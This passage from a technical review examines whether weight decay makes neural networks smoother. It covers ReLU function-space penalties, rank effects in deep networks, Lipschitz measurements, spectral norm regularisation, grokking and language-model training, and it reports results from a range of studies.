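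The formula also shows why the penalty would keep a network from following noise, which the cap on slope left unexplained. Suppose noise puts the targets for the ten points from the earlier sine curve alternately 0.3 above and 0.3 below the curve, starting above. The table compares three functions, each made of straight lines.

| function | data error | cost | regularised error at λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
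| flat line at zero | 2.59 | 0 | 2.59 |
| lines joining the true sine values | 0.45 | 23.9 | 0.93 |
| lines joining the noisy targets | 0 | 84.9 | 1.70 |

No segment of the noisy zigzag is extremely steep, but it turns sharply at almost every point, and the penalty adds up all the turns. Of these three functions, the one that follows the sine has the lowest regularised error for any λ between about 0.007 and 0.09, though the function that actually minimises the error would be a somewhat flattened version of it. Below 0.007 the zigzag has the lowest error of the three, so the penalty suppresses noise only if λ is in the right range, as with the polynomial.

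### Straight lines, rounder curves and cubic splines

Savarese and colleagues proved that when the network must pass through every training point exactly, as it does in the limit of very small λ, joining the points with straight lines and choosing the two outer slopes well always gives the lowest possible penalty. For any positive λ and the usual error functions, some function that minimizes error plus penalty is also made of straight pieces, with every corner at a training input.

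Statisticians who want a smooth curve through points commonly use a cubic spline, which minimises the integral of the *squared* curvature. If a curve's slope changes by 2, evenly over a width w, the integral of its absolute curvature is 2 whatever the width, but the integral of its squared curvature is 4/w, which grows without limit as w shrinks and the bend becomes a sharp corner. The table shows both integrals for three curves through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), each of which is straight outside the data.

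| curve | steepest slope | total slope change (the cost) | squared curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| tent | 1 | 2 | infinite |
| cubic spline | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| parabola 2x − x² | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Of the three, the tent has the gentlest slope and the smallest total change of slope, but most people would call it the least smooth. The squared-weight penalty in a ReLU network suppresses oscillation and unnecessary steepness, but it does not depend on how abruptly the slope changes at a bend.

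Several functions can therefore tie for the lowest penalty. For example, joining the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 0) with straight lines gives slopes of 1, 0 and −1, and a penalty of 2. Replacing the flat top with a parabolic arc that rises to 1.25 also gives a penalty of 2, as does extending the two sides until they meet at a height of 1.5. The prediction at x = 1.5 can therefore be anything from 1 to 1.5 without changing the penalty. Such ties require two neighbouring corners that bend the same way. Only one curve through the three points of the tent has the lowest penalty.

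Savarese and colleagues also found ties in training. They fitted networks of 20 and 100 hidden units to ten points with λ = 0.00001. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but computed different functions, and in places the slope changed gradually where straight lines would have had a corner. Networks with two, three and four hidden layers of 100 units, trained on the same points, also found functions whose one-hidden-layer cost was the lowest possible, though Savarese and colleagues call that result anecdotal.

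These theorems describe the networks with the lowest regularised error, which training may not reach. *A function space analysis of finite neural networks* (Giryes, 2020) cites a related result in which the optimisation itself, from certain starting weights, leads to a cubic spline. The paper also extends part of the theory to finite networks with several layers. Bounded weights limit the slope, and a finite network has finitely many corners on a bounded range of inputs, so its total slope change is finite. This result is much weaker than the one-layer theorem because the limit on total slope change grows with the number of corners, which rises quickly with depth, and because it does not identify the function that the penalty selects.

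### Several inputs

With two inputs, a ReLU unit bends the output surface along a whole straight line, and with more inputs along a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The smallest penalty for one unit is still λ times the size of the crease, |u|‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of the input weight vector. Adding up the crease sizes in a given network is easy, but it is hard to find the smallest penalty for a function directly, without searching over the networks that represent it.

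*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) derives what the penalty measures for a function f of d inputs. The expression uses the Radon transform, the mathematics behind medical CT scans, which records the integral of f over every plane, indexed by the plane's direction and its distance from the origin. To compute the measure, one differentiates the transform d + 1 times with respect to distance, adds up the absolute values over all directions and distances, and multiplies by a constant. With d = 1 this reduces to the total variation of the slope. The paper removes the term for the end slopes by giving the network one extra linear unit with no penalty. Savarese and colleagues showed that an average of the curvature over the whole input space would not work as the measure, because small bumps centred on the data points would fit any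 data set while their average over an unlimited space is zero.

The number of derivatives grows with the number of inputs, and this has some odd consequences:

- Functions whose derivatives up to order d + 1 all have finite integrals have a finite cost. With 99 inputs, that guarantee needs 100 derivatives.
- A bump of height 1 that is (1 − r²)² inside a ball of radius 1, with r the distance from the centre, costs about 46 with three inputs. Shrinking its radius to 0.1 raises the cost to about 460. With five inputs, a bump of the same shape has infinite cost.
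- The pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) has infinite cost, although its slope never exceeds 1.42.

It is useful that the penalty grows as bumps get narrower, because otherwise the fit with the smallest penalty would be a spike on each data point. The penalty is harder to justify for the pyramid, which has gentle slopes. Its creases are short segments, but each unit in a network with one hidden layer makes a crease along an infinite line, so other units have to cancel the rest. Ongie and colleagues proved that this takes unlimited weight for almost any piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded region. Yet a network with two hidden layers computes the pyramid exactly with nine weights of size 1: four units produce the positive and negative parts of x₁ and x₂, and a fifth subtracts their sum from 1. The penalty therefore measures how well a function suits the architecture as much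 as how smooth it is.

Penalised training of this kind also differs from kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of fixed functions with a squared penalty on the coefficients. In a kernel method, if two functions f and g each have norm 1, the squared norms of f + g and f − g must sum to 4. For two ReLU units with creases in different directions, Ongie and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1 for each unit, 2 for their sum and 2 for their difference, so the squared penalties of the sum and difference add up to 8.

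Parhi and Nowak placed these results in the theory of splines. In *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* (2021), they minimised the data error plus a Radon-transform penalty over an infinite-dimensional family of functions, and proved that a finite network with one hidden layer is always among the solutions. In *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation with Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2023), they considered noisy data from a target function for which this penalty is finite. They showed that the network with the lowest sum of data error and squared-weight penalty comes within logarithmic factors of the best accuracy that any method can guarantee, while kernel methods do much worse when there are many input variables.

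Najaf and Ongie (2025), in *Sampling Theory for Super-Resolution with Implicit Neural Representations*, used the preference for few units to reconstruct images from only the low-frequency part of their Fourier transform, much as in an MRI scan. Their network converts a point's coordinates into sines and cosines and passes these through one layer of ReLU units to get the brightness there. They proved that if a network with one hidden unit can produce the image, then with enough of these measurements and a modified form of weight decay, the true image is the only minimum. Under stricter assumptions on the sines and cosines, the result extends to several units. The modified penalty replaces the length of a unit's input weights with a measure of the function the unit computes, so the guarantee does not cover ordinary weight decay.

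### Deeper networks: a penalty on rank

No comparable formula exists for deep ReLU networks in general, so theorists have studied deep networks without activation functions. Such a network multiplies its input by a product of matrices, M = W_L⋯W₁. It can only compute linear functions, but the penalty still applies to the separate layers, and depth changes which M has the smallest penalty.

With one weight per layer, the argument is the same as for a single ReLU unit. If L numbers multiply to ρ, the mean of their squares is at least |ρ|^(2/L), with equality when all have the same size. For matrices, the singular values σⱼ of M, its stretch factors, take the place of ρ. Writing ‖W‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a layer, the smallest possible average over the layers is

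(1/L) Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖² = Σⱼ σⱼ^(2/L)

With two layers, this is the sum of the singular values. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) proves this case in detail. As the number of layers L grows, the power 2/L approaches zero, and the sum approaches the number of nonzero singular values. This is the rank of M, the number of independent input directions that affect the output.

Two matrices can both have squared entries that sum to 4 even if one has a single nonzero singular value, equal to 2, and the other has four, each equal to 1.

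| layers | cost of one singular value of 2 | cost of four singular values of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 4 |

With depth, the matrix of rank 1 has a much lower penalty, but it is also twice as steep in its steepest direction. Here the penalty favours a function that is less smooth, as measured by the Lipschitz constant. It favours functions that don't vary along most input directions, even if they are steep along the remaining few.

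Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this does to a target matrix. Their regularised error is the sum of squared differences between the target and M, plus λ times the average above. The best M keeps the directions of the target and treats each singular value separately. These are the results for three target singular values at λ = 1:

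| target | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.76 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

One layer gives ordinary ridge regression, which halves every value and sets none to zero. With two layers, the penalty subtracts 0.5 from each value and sets anything smaller than 0.5 to zero. With three layers, a target value below 0.877 becomes zero, one just above it becomes about 0.44, and large values barely change. If λ is too high, the whole product collapses to zero. For three layers and a largest target value of 3, this happens at λ of about 5.15. Kamber and Parhi also saw the collapse when they ran gradient descent on random matrices with three and four layers. They had to search extensively for good training settings at each λ, because with three or more layers the regularised error has local minima that are not global.

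*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work showing that the low-rank effect can persist in very deep networks with activations, under specific conditions. The ranks of the layers' outputs then converge to a single number, the "bottleneck rank", which is roughly the smallest dimension that can still represent the data. The paper uses low rank to derive new limits on generalisation error for linear and for fully connected networks.

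### Rank in trained networks

The two-layer case applies almost directly to a transformer's attention scores. If the network does not normalise queries and keys, these scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, with no activation between them. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) measured the rank of this product after pretraining with different strengths of decay. The rank fell steadily as decay rose, but it was still almost full at the usual setting of 0.1, and halving it took a setting of roughly 1.0.

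The broadest measurements are in Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026). Yunis trained an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model, each at four strengths of weight decay, from 0 to 0.1 for the classifier and from 0 to 10 for the others. Yunis measured effective rank, the entropy of the singular values after dividing them by their sum, which is highest when they are all equal and zero when only one is nonzero. Effective rank fell as decay increased in all four networks, and at the highest settings the weights collapsed. Moderate decay could improve performance over no decay.

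The linear theory does not fully explain these results. In a deep linear network at the minimum, the directions that one layer stretches most line up with those of the next layer. Yunis found only weak alignment, except in the language model at the strongest decay. Three of the four networks also used AdamW, which does not minimise the regularised error. Yunis suggests, more loosely, that large singular values grow fastest during training and matter most for the error, so decay mainly shrinks the small ones. Consistent with this, removing the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last left performance close to the full network's.

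*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports a threshold rather than a steady decline in rank as λ increases. Its networks were trained on the SGEMM dataset, which records the running times of a matrix-multiplication routine, with λ set to 0, 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001. Only at 0.001 did each layer's weights align with the features it received, which implies that the weights have low rank. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* shows a similar sudden drop in rank as weight decay increases, from the full dimension of the representation to ten, the number of classes.

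*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports contrary results from measuring how each weight matrix changed during training in networks that had learned algorithms. The entropy of the singular values of these changes was about 0.87 of its maximum at every strength of decay. Cutting all the matrices in the body of the network to rank 50 kept about 88% of the squared size of the changes, but accuracy stayed at chance and began to recover only at ranks of 80 to 100. Stronger decay made the networks harder to compress, because more of what the task required lay in the small singular values. The disagreement with Yunis may come partly from the tasks and from measuring changes in the weights instead of the weights themselves. But the result also shows a weakness of effective rank, since it depends only on the sizes of the singular values, and a small one can be essential to the function.

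## Does a stronger penalty make trained networks vary less? Tests from 2017 to 2026

The exact results for ReLU networks cover one hidden layer and no normalisation. For the deep networks used in practice, we have to measure whether a larger λ gives a smoother function. Since 2017, several groups have trained the same network at several values of λ and estimated how steep the resulting function is. The slope usually falls as λ rises. The evidence on whether the flatter network also predicts better on new data is much more mixed.

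### Measuring how steep a network is

The steepest slope of a network at a given input is the norm of its Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Ordinary software can compute this norm exactly. The Lipschitz constant is the largest such slope over all possible inputs, and no known method computes it exactly for a large network in reasonable time. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, therefore bound it from below by the largest slope at any training point and from above by the product of the layer norms.

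The upper bound found by multiplying the layers' norms can be far larger than the network's true slope. For ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers, trained on ImageNet, the gap was about 40 orders of magnitude, and the upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training began. The product equals the true slope only if each layer's most stretched output points in the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has norm 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged and the true slope is 1. ReLU units that output zero also block some of the steepest routes through the network. These errors compound with depth, so overstating the slope by a factor of 6.3 at each of 50 layers produces a gap of about 10⁴⁰.

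The lower bound seems much closer to the truth. Khromov and Singh trained a small classifier on points in a square, where they could check a million locations. The steepest slope they found was 144, compared with a lower bound of 136 and an upper bound of 389. The slope was highest near the boundary between classes, which runs close to the training points, so the slopes measured at those points come close to the maximum. For a smaller ResNet on ImageNet, they took the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes and blended them into a million new inputs. The typical slope on these blends was less than twice that on the ordinary images. Such a search could still miss a rare steep spot.

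In *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) use an average instead of a maximum. Their "geometric complexity" is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, averaged over the training points. Apart from a constant factor, this is the slope penalty that Bishop derived from input noise. It does not count steep stretches where there are no data.

Both kinds of measurement have a weakness when used to test weight decay. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) points out that multiplying a classifier's output by a positive constant changes its Lipschitz constant but none of its predictions. Weight decay shrinks the last layer, so the measured slope will almost certainly fall somewhat, and the fall may reflect only smaller outputs. The fix, as in the spectral-norm bounds, is to compare the slope with the margin m, the correct class's lead over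 the next-highest output. If the Lipschitz constant is L, a change to the input shorter than m/(√2·L) cannot alter the prediction.

### Raising λ and measuring the slope

The clearest published numbers come from tests on handwritten digits. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) tests a fully connected network, apparently with four layers of 128 units each, at four strengths of weight decay. Its results include certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verification program can prove that no change to the image of length up to 1 would alter the network's answer.

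| λ | test accuracy | certified accuracy | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 58.3% | 102.6 |
| 0.0001 | 96.4% | 59.4% | 100.9 |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 67.5% | 87.0 |
| 0.01 | 94.0% | 84.1% | 40.1 |

These results support the usual claim that smaller weights give smoother functions. The Lipschitz constant falls each time the penalty is increased. Certified accuracy rises, which shows that the outputs did not merely shrink, because scaling the output cannot change which predictions the program certifies. Part of that rise may come from the program, whose bounds are looser when weights are large. Test accuracy also falls with each increase in the penalty, so the smoother network never generalised better.

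In the same experiments, starting a four-layer network from weights three times larger raised its Lipschitz constant to 820 and reduced its certified accuracy to zero, but gave the best test accuracy of all, 97.4%. A two-layer network with 128 units reached 94.2% test accuracy and 86.4% certified accuracy, both slightly better than the four-layer network at λ = 0.01, although its Lipschitz constant was 76, nearly twice as high. Removing two layers was therefore another way to get robustness on this task.

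*Lifted Regression/Reconstruction Networks* (2020) reports results for a less common design, which finds the values of its hidden units by solving an optimisation problem. Stronger decay again made the network more resistant to changes in the input but less accurate. At the weaker of the two settings, the digit classifier had a Lipschitz constant of 0.94 and a median margin of 0.93, so changing a typical image by a distance of up to 0.70 could not change the prediction.

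Larger networks also vary less under a stronger penalty, though these results appear only in plots. Khromov and Singh trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 at several decay strengths, and the steepest slope at the data points fell as decay rose, with a little noise. Dherin and colleagues found that geometric complexity fell as the squared-weight penalty grew. They measured each network when its test accuracy peaked, which can happen at different points in different runs, so some of the difference could reflect training time.

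The ResNet20 result is hard to explain because the network has batch normalisation, and shrinking the weights ahead of a normalisation layer does not change the function. The fall in slope must come from the last layer, from the normalisation gains if the penalty included them, or from the effect of weight decay on the course of training. Khromov and Singh did not separate these possibilities, and they did not adjust the slope for the margin.

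λ is also only one influence on slope among several, and perhaps not the largest. In a fully connected network with 256 hidden units, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training with no penalty at all. Switching from plain gradient descent to Adam raised the slope dramatically. A larger training set raised it too, presumably because a function that has to pass near more points needs more bends. A low slope is not a sign of good learning in itself either: Dherin and colleagues found that geometric complexity fell when they added more noise to the training labels.

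Slope and error are less directly connected than one would expect from the smoothness argument. For a ResNet20 trained with a weight decay of 0.0001, Khromov and Singh found that misclassified images tended to have steeper slopes, but across all images the correlation between slope and loss was only 0.03. They also tried penalising the steepest measured slope directly, on a small set of artificial one-dimensional signals. This improved test loss but barely changed the product of the layer norms. So a smoother function can help, at least on these signals, without smaller layer norms. The method is too slow for general use because it measures the slope at every training point once per epoch.

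### Penalising the largest singular value

A cheaper way to limit slope is to penalise only the norm of each weight matrix, which is its largest singular value σ. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, minimised the data error plus

(λ/2) Σ σ(W)²

summed over the layers. The product of the σ's limits the slope everywhere, including at test points nobody has seen. To find σ, they repeatedly multiply a vector by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. One such multiplication per training step was enough, since the matrix changes little between steps.

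The squared-weight penalty is the sum of the squares of all the singular values of the weight matrices. Yoshida and Miyato argue that weight decay therefore shrinks every direction, including those that carry useful information, while their spectral penalty shrinks only the direction each layer stretches most. Consistent with this, weight decay lowered the whole range of singular values in their trained networks but kept its skewed shape, while the spectral penalty flattened it.

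The study compared the test accuracy of image classifiers trained with each method, using one coefficient for each penalty throughout (0.0001 for weight decay and 0.01 for the spectral norm).

| network and data | batch size | no penalty | weight decay | spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8% | 89.7% | 90.4% |
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 85.8% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6% | 67.2% | 66.9% |
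| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 59.7% | 61.8% | 64.0% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5% | 71.8% | 70.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 63.9% | 67.1% | 69.7% |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4% | 72.3% | 73.5% |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4,096 | 68.6% | 68.9% | 69.7% |

The spectral penalty, which limits slope, gave the best accuracy in six of the eight rows and lost to weight decay by less than a point in the other two. With large batches, it beat weight decay by about one to three points. This is evidence that the penalty can improve generalisation, but weaker evidence that smoothness was the cause, because DenseNet normalises its layers. Any penalty that shrinks a normalised layer's weights also raises its effective learning rate, which might matter most with large batches, where the gradients have less noise.

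Yoshida and Miyato measured how fast the loss changes with the input. As training went on and the gap between training and test accuracy widened, this gradient rose on the test images but fell on the training images.

The fall could have happened without the function becoming flatter at the training points. With cross-entropy, the usual error for classifiers, the gradient of the loss is the slope of the network's outputs multiplied by the difference between the predicted and the correct probabilities. Once the network gives a training image a probability of 0.99 for the right class, that difference is 0.01, and the gradient almost vanishes however steep the outputs are. The gradient on test images could likewise have risen without the function becoming steeper there, because it grows when the network becomes confidently wrong. Part of its correlation with the generalisation gap therefore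 follows from how it is defined, which makes it a weaker measure of smoothness than the Jacobian.

### Transformers with an enforced limit

A penalty only discourages steepness. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, imposed a limit that holds throughout training and measured how much accuracy it takes away. Three parts of a standard transformer stand in the way:

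- Attention, as usually built, has no finite Lipschitz constant. They divided its comparison scores by the vector length d instead of √d, which allows a bound as long as the activations (the numbers passing through the network) stay bounded.
- Each block normally adds its output to its input. Even if the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have one of 2, and twelve such blocks could reach 4,096. They replaced the sum with a weighted average that gives the block a share of 1/N, where N is the number of layers.
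- Layer normalisation can magnify tiny differences, so they removed it.

After every training step, they brought the weight matrices back under a fixed norm. One of their methods applies two cubic polynomials to the singular values, first x − αx³ and then x + αx³. With α = 0.01, a singular value of 1 becomes 0.9997 and one of 5 becomes 4.28. Weight decay would shrink both by the same fraction.

They tested the method on a language model with 145 million weights. Accuracy here is the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) in unseen text that the model predicts correctly.

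| largest norm allowed per matrix | guaranteed Lipschitz bound | training text, tokens | accuracy | largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit, standard design | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

When the bound on how much the network could vary was small enough to be informative, accuracy fell by nearly half. Matching the standard model's accuracy took four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to rule anything out. The activations stayed about a thousand times smaller than in the standard model, which Newhouse and colleagues take as a sign that the network operates far from its worst case. The same design with no limit on the weights diverged during training, so the constraint clearly helped optimisation. Showing that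 the function is smooth would require measuring how much it varies at the data, which the bound does not do.

On smaller tasks, a tight bound reduced performance much less. A transformer trained on Shakespeare with a bound under 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29, against 1.47 for an older baseline that used a different optimiser and may have been poorly tuned. Two plain networks trained on CIFAR-10 both reached about 45% accuracy. The one trained using AdamW with weight decay had a bound of 7,619, while the one trained using Muon with the cubic method had a bound of 15.2 and kept its accuracy under much larger adversarial changes (changes chosen to fool it). Scaling the output could not have produced that difference, so this is good evidence that limiting the norms made the network less sensitive.

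Weight decay was a rather inefficient way to limit slope. Across 2,400 training runs, it gave a better combination of low loss and a low bound on slope with Muon than with AdamW, probably because Muon's fixed step size turns decay into a strict limit on the size of each matrix. But Newhouse and colleagues also compared seven methods under Muon on CIFAR-10. The three that act directly on the largest singular values came within a percentage point of the accuracy Muon reached with weight decay, with a smaller bound on slope.

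### Grokking: generalisation long after memorisation

Weight decay can greatly improve test accuracy even on tasks where the idea of smoothness hardly applies. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables such as division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96. One network, trained on half of the table, got nearly every training entry right within 1,000 steps. It showed almost no sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to get nearly all the unseen entries right. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement grokking. Of the changes to training that they tried, weight decay helped most, more than halving the data the network needed to generalise within a fixed number of steps.

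One account credits the falling size of the weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed that networks of many sizes of weight can fit the training data, but only those within a certain range of sizes generalise. A network that starts with large weights memorises first, and decay then slowly brings the weights down into the good range. Once the training error is near zero its gradient hardly matters, so the weights shrink by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step. To go from length r₀ to length r₁ they need about

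ln(r₀/r₁) / (ηλ)

steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, halving the weights takes about 700 steps, and with λ = 0.01 it takes about 70,000. The delay should therefore be inversely proportional to λ. Liu and colleagues supported the account from both sides: they produced grokking on handwritten digits by starting from unusually large weights, and they nearly removed it on arithmetic tasks by holding the weights at a fixed, smaller length.

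Grokking does not require weight decay, though. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, produced it in a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent with no penalty. In their explanation, the network at first fits the data by adjusting its output while its hidden units barely change, and it generalises only when the hidden units start to learn features that suit the task. Weight decay can speed up this shift to feature learning, but other things can cause it too. Small weights may therefore accompany generalisation without causing it.

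Two more recent accounts focus on rank rather than total weight size. Yunis connects grokking with falling rank, so that the network generalises as its matrices come to rely on fewer directions. The measurements in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* are hard to reconcile with this, because networks that had learned algorithms needed many directions.

The theory of Wang and colleagues comes closest to explaining the delay in generalising by smoothness. It treats the delay as the time that oscillation around the training points takes to die down. The theory requires long enough training near the best fit and an approximately homogeneous network, which roughly means that scaling the weights scales the output in a predictable way. Because these conditions apply layer by layer, the theory allows some layers to start generalising before others. It gives an upper limit on the oscillation rather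 than a measurement, and it assumes that the all-zero weight vector is a stationary point of the data error.

Modular arithmetic is also a poor test of smoothness. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so there is no input between 41 and 42, and the correct answers jump from one entry of the table to the next. Grokking shows that weight decay can have a large effect on generalisation, but the smoothness argument doesn't explain that effect because it is about what happens between neighbouring data points.

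### Language models: lower training loss

Pretraining uses most of a language model's text only once or a few times, so the model has little chance to fit noise in particular examples. Its loss on new text stays close to its training loss. Weight decay therefore has little overfitting to prevent, yet developers use it routinely, which suggests it has some other benefit.

In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found that decay lowered the training loss of small language models, which a penalty cannot do if training finds the minimum of the regularised error. They attributed this to decay keeping the effective learning rate higher, which speeds up early training, while the usual reduction of the learning rate at the end removes the extra noise. Decay also prevented sudden jumps in the loss when they trained with 16-bit numbers, a common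 way to save memory and time. Both findings are about optimisation. For image classifiers trained on the same data many times, they argued instead that decay strengthens a regularising effect of gradient noise, which bears on generalisation.

The equilibrium between decay and gradient steps has since been used to choose training settings. Developers want to tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. One popular recipe, μP, scales the learning rate with layer width so that each step changes the network's internal signals by a similar amount. Its derivation assumes that the updates line up with the signals in a particular way. According to Saether and colleagues, Kosson and others found in 2025 that this assumption fails early in practical training, after which "independent" weight decay keeps the updates stable and lets the learning rate carry over to larger models.

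Independent here means that each step shrinks the weights by a fraction λ, whatever the learning rate η. The equilibrium turning angle is then √(2λ) instead of √(2ηλ), so scaling η with width doesn't change how fast the layers turn. λ then specifies a rate of change and has nothing to do with how smooth the final function should be.

### Does decay make training stable?

People who train large models often say that weight decay stabilises training. Saether and colleagues tested one meaning of this in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) by measuring sharpness, the largest second derivative of the error with respect to the weights. Sharpness normally climbs during training and settles at about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Weight decay slowed the climb in every network they tried, and in fully connected networks it also lowered the level at which sharpness settled.

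The mechanism is simple to sketch. Write S for the sharpness. The data gradient pushes S upward at some rate α. Decay pulls all the weights towards zero, which changes S at the rate −λ(w·∇S), where w·∇S measures how fast S would rise if every weight grew in proportion. Together,

rate of change of S = α − λ(w·∇S)

The sharpness S stops rising when w·∇S reaches α/λ, so doubling λ halves that threshold. The full derivation adds a small correction of λ. In the fully connected networks with strong decay, w·∇S crossed the threshold before the sharpness reached 2/η, so the sharpness settled below that value. In the convolutional networks, w·∇S stayed below the threshold while the sharpness rose to its usual level.

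Even with lower sharpness, the loss did not fall steadily throughout training. In a fully connected network with λ = 0.02, it fell steadily for about 7,000 steps, then began to rise on many individual steps while still falling on average, as happens when a network is at the limit of stability. Weight decay changed that limit and delayed the point at which the network reached it, but the network still reached it. The stronger decay settings did not raise the test loss.

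These experiments used small networks and the whole data set at every step, so they do not show what happens in a language model. They also concern how the error depends on the weights, whereas smoothness concerns how the output depends on the input. The two are connected through the first layer. Let δ be the derivative of the output with respect to the weighted sums Wx, where W is the first layer's weights and x is the input. The derivative with respect to W then has size ‖δ‖‖x‖, and the slope with respect to x is at most ‖W‖‖δ‖. Reducing the derivative with respect to W therefore tends to reduce the slope with respect to x, provided that ‖W‖ does not grow. Dherin and colleagues make a related argument for deeper networks. Saether and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the weight derivatives fell as λ rose, which is consistent with a flatter function, but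 they did not measure the slope with respect to the input.

### A robot arm for which every increase in λ hurt

Not every network benefits from a stronger penalty. In *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning*, Huebotter, Lanillos and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to reach for targets. They used spiking neurons, which add up input over time and send out a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. One network predicts how the arm will move, and a second chooses the movements. They applied the squared-weight penalty to both networks, with λ at 0, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

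As λ rose, the arm learned more slowly, the errors of both networks increased, and the gradients grew much larger, especially in the prediction network. The arm still learned the task to some degree at every setting, but even λ = 0.001 reduced the time it spent on target. Huebotter and colleagues don't discuss 0.0001 separately, so the harm at that setting may have been slight. They switched the penalty off for all later experiments.

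Their explanation is that the arm collects new data continuously, so there is little overfitting to prevent. That explains why decay didn't improve generalisation, but it can't be the whole reason for the harm, because language models also train on a stream of fresh data and gain from decay. One likely difference is that shrinking the weights before a normalisation layer leaves the function unchanged and only raises the effective learning rate. A spiking neuron has to reach a threshold, so smaller incoming weights make it fire less, and Huebotter and colleagues did see somewhat less firing at higher λ. They also added the penalty to the error and trained with Adam, a combination that shrinks weights with small gradients fastest, so decoupled decay might have done less damage.

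The smoothness argument does not apply to these units in any case, because it requires an activation with a bounded slope, and a neuron that jumps from silence to a pulse does not have one. The study provides evidence about optimisation and how well the arm performed, but it does not show whether small weights made the arm's movements smoother.
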